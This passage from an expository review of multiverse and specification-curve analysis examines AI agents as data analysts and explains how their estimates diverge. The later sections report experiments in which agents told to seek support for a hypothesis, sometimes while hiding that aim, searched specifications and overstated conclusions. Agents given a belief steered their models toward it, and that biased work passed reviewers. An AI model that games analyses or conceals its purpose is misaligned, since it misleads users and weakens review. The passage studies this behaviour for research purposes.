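1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the number of significant results in the more common direction.
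3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled data gave a summary at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value was 0.85. Using the median estimate as the summary gave a p-value of 0.46.

A third summary, the share of estimates with the same sign, gave a p-value of 0.16, although 99% of the estimates from the real data were positive. Correlated specifications tend to share a sign even when no effect exists, so agreement on sign across hundreds of specifications is much weaker evidence than it looks.

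The same procedure supported the finding, from an experiment with fictitious job applications, that applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. The difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications (joint p below 0.002). The experimenters had also claimed that these applicants gained less from a better résumé, but that result was significant in only 13 of the 90 specifications, and only one of its three joint tests gave a p-value below 0.05.

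Shuffling is valid only if any hurricane could have received any name. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which resamples the data instead. The joint test prevents a researcher from picking one lucky specification from the list, but it does not protect against a badly chosen list.

### When the options are not equivalent

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that medians and counts of significant results make sense only if the options are interchangeable. Options can differ in how well they measure a variable, which effect they estimate, or how precisely they estimate it. If each of five decisions has two options and one is better, only one specification in 32 (3%) makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the figure is 0.4%. Medians and counts then mostly reflect analyses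 that include at least one worse choice.

Their criticism applies to the study that introduced vibration of effects, in which Patel, Burford and Ioannidis tested predictors of death while adjusting for every combination of 13 covariates. That makes 8,192 models for each predictor. The covariates included heart disease, diabetes and physical activity. Adjusting for heart disease hides any harm a predictor does by causing heart disease, and leaving out physical activity may bias the estimate. The estimates should therefore change with the covariates, and this doesn't mean they are unstable.

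Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated 300 people in whom inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 standard deviations on depression. They crossed 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, so a researcher who trusted it would have concluded that the effect did not exist. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and these were split between positive and negative.

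Much of the trouble came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulation. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. The adjustment therefore creates a negative association that cancels the real one.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend that researchers combine options in one grid only when they have good reason to think them equivalent, keep only the better option where one is clearly better, and run separate grids where they cannot tell. In the simulation, this replaced the 1,216 specifications with two grids of six specifications each, one without fatigue and one with it. For the average of the three better markers, adjusted for age and pain, the correlations in the simulated data imply an estimate of about 0.12 without fatigue and −0.04 with it. A reader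 would see from the separate grids that the answer depends on what causes fatigue, which is more useful than a median near zero.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, accept these distinctions in theory but doubt that researchers can apply them reliably. Social scientists often do not know which variables cause which, so the uncertain case will be common and the number of separate grids will grow. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. A researcher could also classify two options as equivalent after seeing which classification supports the preferred result. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each classification with evidence or theory. This helps readers spot bad reasons, but it rules out choosing by result only if researchers settle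 the classification before running any analysis.

Whether mixing estimands is a fault also depends on the purpose of the grid. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a critic of a published study may include analyses with different estimands, as long as the original researchers might plausibly have used them. The fertility grid is a fair criticism by that standard. Someone who wants to know the size of an effect needs a single estimand. Even then, a positive result in 70% of the specifications does not mean the effect has a 70% chance of being positive, because the specifications overlap and some deserve more trust than others.

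A dispute about teenagers and digital technology shows how much the conclusion can depend on which analyses are listed. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues ran their own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that Orben and Przybylski's specifications included more than 15,000 measures of well-being built from single questions or subsets of questions. One full questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores was signal rather than noise. For a single question from it, the figure was about 0.14. Because of the extra noise, a correlation measured with that question would be only about 40% as large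 as one measured with the full questionnaire. The thousands of extra specifications therefore made Orben and Przybylski's result look more thorough than it was, though this doesn't show that Twenge and colleagues were right.

### Ten published papers assessed by AI agents

Large grids used to take a lot of skilled labour. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao hand the work to AI agents. They had first let 150 agents analyse one dataset freely, and many had merely rediscovered the same forks, so they asked a single agent to list the forks and gave the other tasks to separate agents:

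- The reproduction agent recalculates the published estimate. Nothing else starts until it succeeds.
- The brainstorming agent lists every option it can find for each fork, including doubtful ones, without judging them.
- The validation agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions from specification-curve analysis. It also selects the grid and the method for calculating p-values before any agent has run an alternative.
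- The implementation agent writes and runs the code.
- The review agent checks the code and sends it back if it finds a serious error.

Two more agents compare the most important forks with the paper's discussion of them and assemble a report. No agent checks its own work. The reviews found five errors serious enough to stop the process and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

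Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten non-experimental papers on information systems, finance and economics, all from one management journal's archive of more than 400 data and code packages. They picked three papers while building the system and two for their topics, and drew the other five at random from a single year. They dropped none after seeing the results. Even so, ten papers chosen this way cannot show how fragile the journal's articles are in general.

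The brainstorming agents listed 1,857 options, and the validation agents rated 281 of them invalid. For each paper, the system crossed valid options at the four to eight most consequential forks and added some questionable options. This produced 1,755 estimates in total. The cost ranged from $28 to $96 a paper, with a median of $56, and the agents typically worked for about three hours.

The survival rate is the share of specifications that support a paper's conclusion, meaning that the estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05 under the method the validation agent selected. The six-specification tutoring grid would have a survival rate of 33%, although all six estimates have the same sign. Gao and Xiao also calculate how much the survival rate differs between the options at each fork. For the decision about the ill pupil, the difference is 67 percentage points.

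| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Level of the error calculation |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Level of the error calculation |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Method for calculating p-values |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Selected subsample |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Use of already-treated units for comparison |
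| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Form of the treatment variable |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and error calculation |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Method for calculating p-values |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for an earlier trend |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Failed check for an effect before treatment |

A low survival rate does not show that a paper is wrong. In Paper C, the median estimate was 1.2 times the published one. The treatment applied to whole geographic areas, but Paper C calculated its standard errors as if smaller units provided independent evidence. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, which weakens the evidence for the effect without providing evidence against it. In Paper B, only 9% of specifications survived, yet a second research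 design outside the grid consistently supported the conclusion.

Paper E's result is more doubtful, because 78% of its estimates had the opposite sign. Its published effect came entirely from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment. A high survival rate can also be misleading. Nearly half of Paper J's specifications survived, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment began.

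The survival rate also depends on which model builds the grid. The main assessments used Anthropic's models. An OpenAI model repeated the whole process and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On the other four, the OpenAI model's survival rates were very different, at 0% instead of 30% for Paper A, 0% instead of 78% for Paper D's first outcome, 38% instead of 0% for Paper H, and 46% instead of 10% for Paper I. The first three differences arose mainly because the models used different methods to calculate p-values. On Paper I, the OpenAI model did not include an adjustment for an earlier trend. Separating the agents' duties caught coding errors, but it could not settle disagreements about method or add an analytic choice that no agent had listed.

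These problems have less effect on the comparison with each paper's own text. In five of the ten papers, Gao and Xiao found a specific reassurance that the paper's data did not support. One paper stated that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment assignment did not change the results, but when the agents did this, all its main results lost statistical significance.

### When a language model labels the data

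All these grids start from data that someone has already measured. When the data are texts, someone has to label them first, for example as politically left or right, and many researchers now use a language model for this. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions researchers draw from such labels.

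Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 models with a range of prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with the reference labels.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish the risk of an honest mistake from the opportunity for a dishonest one. The risk is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable combination of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, which was about 31% for the most capable models they tested and 50% for the smallest. The opportunity exists if at least one combination gives the wrong conclusion a researcher wants. At least one combination could produce a significant result for each of 94.4% of the hypotheses with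 no true effect, and at least one could reverse the direction of each of 68.3% of the true differences. More capable models made fewer mistakes, so today's models would probably do better than those of 2025.

Even a highly accurate model can produce a false difference between groups if its errors are more common in one of them. Suppose half the sentences in both parties' manifestos are right-wing. A model labels all 10,000 Labour sentences correctly but wrongly marks 200 of the 10,000 Conservative sentences as right-wing. The model is 99% accurate overall, yet its labels make the Conservative manifesto 52% right-wing and the Labour manifesto 50%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.005. Labelling more sentences with the same error rates would make this false difference more statistically significant.

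Baumann and colleagues found that choices about prompts accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain in the risk of error, while the nature of the task accounted for 21%. The small share means that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. A few rewordings were still enough to produce almost any result, because each one changes some labels and so gives a dishonest researcher another chance to get the result they want. The strongest predictor of error was how close a result was to the significance threshold. Near a p-value of 0.05, almost 70% of conclusions were wrong.

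Human labels offered the best protection against false positives. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the models' errors brought false positives down to the intended level, but they also raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

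## AI analysts given neutral instructions

Human analysts may disagree because they differ in training, ambition or beliefs. Copies of one language model have the same training and no career incentives. If they still reach different answers from the same data and neutral instructions, the differences must come from randomness in how the model makes the choices the question leaves open.

This matters because AI agents already do research without human guidance. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, agents at the Social Catalyst Lab have written 651 papers this way, evaluating policies and programmes. A reader of one of these papers cannot tell what a second run would have found.

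Five experiments from 2026 repeated the same analysis many times. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested. The newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but analyses still involve choices with no single right answer.

### Repeating the same request

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token, but in practice its output can still vary.

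Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much this variation matters in a routine task. They used 12 annual files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with the usual inconsistent names and missing values. The model had to combine the files, identify people reappointed to the same post, calculate each department's reappointment rate for each year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. They planned four temperatures, and gave the instructions either all at once or one step at a time. Ten runs of each of the 48 combinations made 480 attempts. (GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, so all its runs used the default.)

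The instructions named the outcome, the explanatory variable and the type of regression, so the models had little freedom in the analysis itself. The estimates still fell into separate clusters, and some slopes were positive while others were negative. Even at temperature zero, the same instructions did not always produce the same results.

Most of the differences came from data preparation. Some programs left out files or misread years. A program has to sort the records to recognise a reappointment, and programs that broke ties differently counted different records as a person's first appointment. Some programs also dropped records with no department name, which changed the regression sample.

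These differences rarely changed the conclusion. Most t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) were close to zero, as in a human analyst's version. None exceeded 2 in absolute value when the model received one step at a time, but a few did when it received the whole task at once, and an analyst could have reported those as significant. The models could not revise their code after seeing the output. If they could have, they might have noticed a missing file, but they would have had less reason to reconsider how they broke a tie.

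Bertran and colleagues let their agents inspect results and revise, and fixed the estimand so that the agents could not disagree by answering different questions. They used three datasets:

- the red-card records, with the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card as the estimand
- a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, with the ratio of average task times with and without AI
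- American election surveys, with a standardised coefficient for the link between watching television news and holding policy views that do not match one's ideology.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B or Qwen3 235B. One of the five sets of instructions was neutral and called for rigour and transparency, while the others assigned a belief or called for support for the hypothesis. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them.

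The auditor rejected 23% of the neutral runs. The rate was 5% for Sonnet 4.5, 19% for Qwen3 235B, and 29% for both Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, but the auditor was also Sonnet 4.5, and a model may be less likely to reject analyses that resemble its own.

Runs still disagreed with the estimand fixed and the rejected runs removed. On the survey data, p-values varied widely under every set of instructions, including the neutral one. Estimates ranged from negative to positive, but that range includes runs whose instructions favoured an answer, so it may overstate how much neutral agents disagree. On the other two datasets, the share of runs reporting support for the hypothesis differed substantially between models given the same instructions.

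### The forks behind the disagreement

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), the pilot that preceded the AI assessment of ten published papers, shows more precisely where agents given neutral instructions differ. Gao and Xiao ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 of them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The data, about seven billion rows, covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because, in trial runs without one, agents had found and copied each other's work.

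The agents had to assess whether six features of the market had changed over the decade and estimate the yearly trend in each. Gao and Xiao converted the trends to percentages of each measure's average level. They summarised disagreement among the estimates with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| What might have changed | Median trend (% a year) | Interquartile range | Most important fork | Variance explained by that fork | Interquartile range among agents that chose the same option |
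|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% | 1.45–2.73 (grouped by measure) |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithm or original scale | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26–3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithm or original scale | 21% | 0.005–0.12 |
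| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% | 1.35–2.59 (excluding six agents) |

Trading volume is the clearest case. The agents were asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed. Ninety measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both findings were right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the decade, so investors traded fewer shares for more money. By choosing a measure, each agent also chose an estimand, as the human teams that studied immigration had.

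By contrast, the instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The instructions also defined the realised spread, roughly what a dealer earns on a trade once the price has had time to move, but they did not specify how to average it across trades. Agents that counted all trades equally got different results from those that gave large trades more weight.

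Some analytic choices were small enough that readers of a finished report could miss them. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next and should be close to zero in an efficient market. Agents that used its absolute value found a median trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

The forks explain less of the variance for volatility than you would expect from the narrow ranges in the last column. Most agents that chose the same option produced nearly identical estimates, so a few extreme estimates must account for much of the remaining variance.

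*When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that the interquartile range of the agents' answers was between 0.6 and 15 times the standard error that a typical agent reported, and more than three times for four of the six questions. Normal sampling error alone would have made it about 1.35 times. A user who saw one agent's answer and standard error would therefore often have greatly underestimated how far away another agent's answer might be.

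#### Habits of particular models

Much of the variation came from stable differences between the two models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. For the quoted spread, 90% of the Sonnet agents kept the original scale, while 86% of the Opus agents used logarithms. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions.

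Such habits can hide a fork in the analysis. Half of the Sonnet agents measured volume in dollars, but 80% of the Opus agents did. If Gao and Xiao had run only Opus agents, the interquartile range would have shown almost no disagreement about volume, because it ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the estimates.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* includes a check with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, running on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Their median trends for the quoted spread and volatility were almost the same as the Claude agents'. But 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume was 1.7, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8%, close to the result from Claude agents that also used dollars. The question was equally ambiguous for both groups, but the Codex agents' agreement hid the ambiguity.

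### When agents read each other's work

Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would make the agents' results converge, following the design of the human finance project. Two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored each report and wrote comments, and the agents revised their work. After that, every agent received the five highest-rated reports and could revise again. All three stages cost $1,558, while the human project took an estimated 27 person-years.

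| Question | Interquartile range working alone | After AI review | After example reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

In response to the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But each agent received different comments, and about as many estimates moved away from the median as towards it, so the spread stayed almost the same. In the human project, the spread fell by 47% over four stages of work, though its questions and data were mostly different.

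The example reports had a much stronger effect, because every agent saw the same five. For price impact, four of the five examples used the same measure. Of the 60 agents that had used a different measure, the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to the measure in those four examples. Within groups of agents that converged on a measure, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%. But the overall spread fell on only three questions, rose on two and did not change on one.

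The agents' results on the volume question suggest that they were imitating the examples rather than learning from them. Two of the examples measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one by the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the examples had contained a good argument for either measure, most of the switching should have gone in one direction.

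Copying also created new disagreement. For market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation adopted the variance ratio from the top reports. Some copied a signed version and found a trend of about +5.5% a year, while others used absolute values and found almost no trend. The overall spread more than doubled.

The price impact result is harder to interpret, since agents might have had good reasons to prefer the measure that most of the examples used. Every agent saw the same highly rated reports, so the experiment cannot show whether the reports persuaded agents to use that measure or agents just copied it. Giving some agents poorly rated reports would have tested whether they followed good arguments or whatever they were shown.

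### Whether agents explore more than people

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, found that AI analysts keep to a narrow set of methods, while Alizadeh and colleagues reported that theirs matched or exceeded the methodological diversity of human teams. These two comparisons with human teams seem to conflict, but mostly do not if one separates the number of specifications that agents run, the variety of methods among them, and the spread of the resulting estimates.

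#### GPT-5.2 and the finance teams

Huang and colleagues used the same six hypotheses and futures-market data as the 164 human finance teams. Because the trading records were confidential, they gave GPT-5.2 the teams' instructions and a description of the data, and it wrote code without seeing the records. The researchers ran the code on their own computers and sent any error messages back to the model until the code worked. They collected 158 runs, each with one estimate per hypothesis.

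The runs used far fewer methods than the human teams did. Huang and colleagues give these shares for the hypothesis about market efficiency:

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes between periods | 58% | 0% |
| Analyse daily figures | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or limit outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the opening or closing of the market | 24% | 0% |

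Three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, made similar choices.

The AI runs' estimates also usually varied less than the human teams', although this depends on the measure of spread. The range containing the middle 80% of estimates was narrower for the AI runs on five of the six hypotheses. For market efficiency, it was 7.5 percentage points a year for the AI runs and 27.3 for the human teams. The interquartile range was narrower for the AI runs on only three hypotheses.

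The large exception was the share of their trades that clients executed as market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. The middle 80% of AI estimates spanned 120 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human teams. A tenth of the runs estimated that this share grew by 120% a year or more, which is implausible for a share that cannot exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues also replaced each run's estimate with the one from the closest path through a standard list of forks, and the interquartile range for this hypothesis fell to zero. The disagreement must therefore have come from something outside the list, quite possibly mistakes in code that the model wrote without seeing the data.

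Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human results an "AI error", but they do not assume that the human teams were right. Most of the human teams averaged relative changes, which can badly bias the results when daily data are noisy. Daily changes compound, so scaling up the average daily change does not give the average yearly change. When the researchers recalculated the human teams' results with the standard list of forks, some estimates fell below −100,000% a year. GPT-5.2 avoided this problem by always fitting a straight line. In a blog post, Menkveld (2026) calls this choice a benevolent AI error.

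#### Claude Code, Codex and the immigration teams

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to newer agents that had access to the data. They ran Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, 20 times each with neutral instructions, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams chosen at random from the 73.

Claude Code ran 1,058 specifications, about three times as many as Codex (359) or the human teams (342). But running more specifications does not necessarily mean using more methods, since an agent can run dozens of small variations on one model.

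To measure variety, Alizadeh and colleagues coded every specification on 174 yes-or-no features, such as whether it included a particular country. They scored each pair of specifications by dividing the number of features that both had by the number that at least one had, so identical specifications score 1. The median score was 0.70 for pairs of Codex specifications, and about 0.45 for pairs of Claude Code specifications and for pairs of human ones. Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications but used a narrower range of methods. Claude Code ran many more specifications than the human teams, with about the same variety.

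However, Claude Code made different choices from the human teams. It usually put both the share of immigrants and the flow of new immigrants into its main model, which none of the sampled human teams did. Half of its runs used only the 13 countries in the original published paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Across roughly 857,000 pairs of specifications from different groups, no two were identical.

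Greater variety did not produce a wider spread of estimates. On average, 19% of the estimates in a Claude Code run were significantly negative and 4% were significantly positive. The figures were 23% and 16% for Codex, and 22% and 19% for the sampled human teams. Claude Code's estimates were also less spread out than the human ones for housing, health and the combined scale of support for social policies.

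Each run then had to give a verdict on the hypothesis, and two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs supported it. Two randomly chosen Claude Code runs would therefore have disagreed 19% of the time, and two Codex runs 27% of the time. The figure for the human teams in the original study is 39% if their 89 conclusions are sorted into "supported" and everything else. Earlier research may partly explain the agents' agreement, because they could search the web, where both the original paper and the human teams' results were available.

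| Study | AI analyst | Number of specifications compared with human teams | Variety of methods | Spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | The same, one estimate per hypothesis | Much narrower | Mostly narrower, much wider for one hypothesis |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.5 | About the same | Narrower | Similar |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Three times as many | About the same, with different choices | Narrower |

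None of these analysts used a wider variety of methods than the human teams by these measures. But Claude Code ran more specifications, which gives whoever writes the conclusion more results to choose from, even if most are alike.

### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Running the same agent many times and taking the majority result protects against occasional mistakes, such as a run that leaves out a file, but not against errors that all the copies share.

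Suppose each of *n* runs has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

More runs shrink only the second term. If the correlation between runs is ρ, *n* runs are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs are equivalent to about two independent runs. Leamer's volunteers had the same problem, since measuring the coin more often could not correct the errors in their rulers.

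Readers cannot judge how serious the problem is from the results alone. An error that all the runs share moves them together, so the expected variance between runs is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of each run's total error and ρ is the fraction of that variance that all the runs share. For a given σ², the runs therefore look more consistent when they share more of their error.

The Codex agents' treatment of volume shows how this can happen. If a model habitually counts shares, 34 of 35 copies will do so whether the user cares about shares or money. Their agreement is evidence of the habit, but it gives almost no reason to think shares suit the question better than money.

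Comparing models from several companies helps, as it did here with Codex and Claude, but the models may share habits. On market efficiency, the only question common to both finance experiments, all 150 Claude agents and all 158 GPT-5.2 runs fitted a straight-line trend. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged this. Fitting a straight line happened to avoid a serious bias, but the agents would have agreed just as completely if it had caused one. Bertran and colleagues also warn that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data.

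Disagreement is more informative. When 90 agents report that volume rose and 60 report that it fell, the user learns that the question needs to be more precise. A user who runs only Codex will probably not learn this.

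## AI analysts given a belief or a preferred result

People who ask an AI analyst a question may mention what they expect to find, or ask outright for evidence to support it. Researchers can test how much this affects the analysis by changing only the prompt while keeping the data, question and model fixed.

The experiments use two kinds of prompt. One gives the agent a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, but still asks for a rigorous analysis. The other asks for results that support a hypothesis, and usually had the larger effect. The effect of a belief alone varied across experiments, from none detected to large.

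### Asking for support

Bertran and colleagues wrote five personas, which describe the analyst's attitude in the prompt. One was neutral. The sceptical persona described an analyst who suspected the hypothesis was false, and the favourable persona described one who was convinced it was true but was supposed to follow sound practice. The other two told agents to search widely for the most supportive analysis they could defend and to present it as the main result. The stronger of these made maximum support the agent's primary goal and told it not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report. Even these two prohibited inventing data.

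In all three datasets, agents reported support for the hypothesis least often with the sceptical persona and most often with the strongest request for support. The difference was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the trial of AI assistance for programmers. These figures combine the effects of a push against the hypothesis and a push towards it. But results under the sceptical and favourable personas differed only modestly, so the request for support must account for most of the gap.

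The AI auditor rejected many more runs when the prompt had asked for support.

| Runs rejected by the auditor | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Told to seek support | Told so more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
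| All models | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

The first three columns are almost identical in the bottom row, so a belief alone did not lead to more analyses the auditor considered invalid. In runs told to seek support, the auditor much more often found that the agent had searched through specifications or overstated its conclusion. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas, most clearly in the programming trial, but did not close it. Under the strongest request, 43% of runs still passed.

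Unlike most readers, the auditor also read the full record of each run, including analyses that the agent had tried and abandoned, so it could see a search that the final report left out. Even so, its rejection rate for Haiku 4.5 hardly rose under the strongest request. Haiku may have searched less than the other models, or its searches may have ended in analyses that looked more ordinary, but the rejection rates don't show which.

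### Giving the agent only a belief

Miao and colleagues found that giving an AI analyst a belief could change its estimates even when it wasn't asked for a particular result. They chose four questions on which published researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for social programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph based on a position in the literature. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

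The agents ran in Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 runs for each persona on each question. Each run had ten rounds. In each round, the agent had to fit ten models and could use all its earlier results to decide what to try next. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On the immigration question, the average final estimate was 0.020 higher for agents with the pro-immigration persona than for those with the anti-immigration one. That is a difference of 2 percentage points in support for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.028 for the human teams that studied immigration, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The evidence that beliefs influenced the human teams is weak, which limits what can be learned from this comparison. The gap between the agents is much better evidence of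 an effect, because the researchers assigned the beliefs.

The average z-scores of the agents' two personas also differed more, by 5.7 compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader judging by statistical significance would therefore have thought the agents had strong evidence for contradictory answers.

To check whether real patterns in the data were responsible, Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. This removed any systematic link between immigration and attitudes, but the two personas still differed by 0.008 because the agents were finding chance patterns that suited their assigned beliefs. The gap was less than half as large as in the real data, which suggests that agents had more ways to support those beliefs when using the real data. For example, immigrants' share of the population and the flow of new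 immigrants gave different results.

The personas also produced different results on the other three questions. On immigration, Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they used Codex with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Code, and when they told every agent to estimate the effect of immigrants' population share on a single combined measure of support. The second check rules out the possibility that the two personas differed only because they chose different estimands.

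#### How the belief entered the analysis

Because the agents recorded every model, Miao and colleagues could divide the gap into two parts. Exploration was how much the gap changed from the average model in round 1 to the average model in round 10. Selection was how much it changed further from the round 10 average to the model the agent finally chose.

In the first round, opposing personas produced nearly the same results on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily over later rounds and again at the final choice of model, and both increases were substantial on every question. A reviewer who checked only whether an agent had picked its favourite from its list of models would miss the earlier increase, because the agent's belief had already influenced which models were on the list.

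Two agents' notes on the immigration data show how this happened. Both had fitted simple regressions and found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded its estimates as a consistent negative relationship. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the results, and planned to adjust for them in the next round. Many statisticians would recommend this standard adjustment whatever the first result had been, but applying it only after an unwelcome result biases the analysis.

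Across all the agents' models, those that adjusted for stable differences between countries were somewhat less likely to give positive estimates, so this adjustment was not a reliable way to get a positive result. But an agent does not need to know in advance which choice will help. It will tend to end up with results that fit its belief if it keeps revising its model when a result conflicts with that belief and stops when one agrees.

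Some choices followed the personas more directly. The odds of using the flow of new immigrants were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents, and flows tended to give positive estimates. In general, the more an analytic choice favoured positive results, the more often pro-immigration agents used it relative to anti-immigration agents.

#### What reviewers could see

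An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, judged whether each of the 160 final analyses contained an error serious enough that readers should not trust the estimate. It passed 137 of them (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. All the gaps described above come from analyses that passed.

People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. On average, an individual reviewer passed 69%.

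These rates show that biased selection can produce analyses that look acceptable, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Before the AI review, another agent had checked the final code and corrected the statistical inference where needed. The reviewers read a structured summary of each specification, with about as much detail as a typical publication. They did not see the other 99 models.

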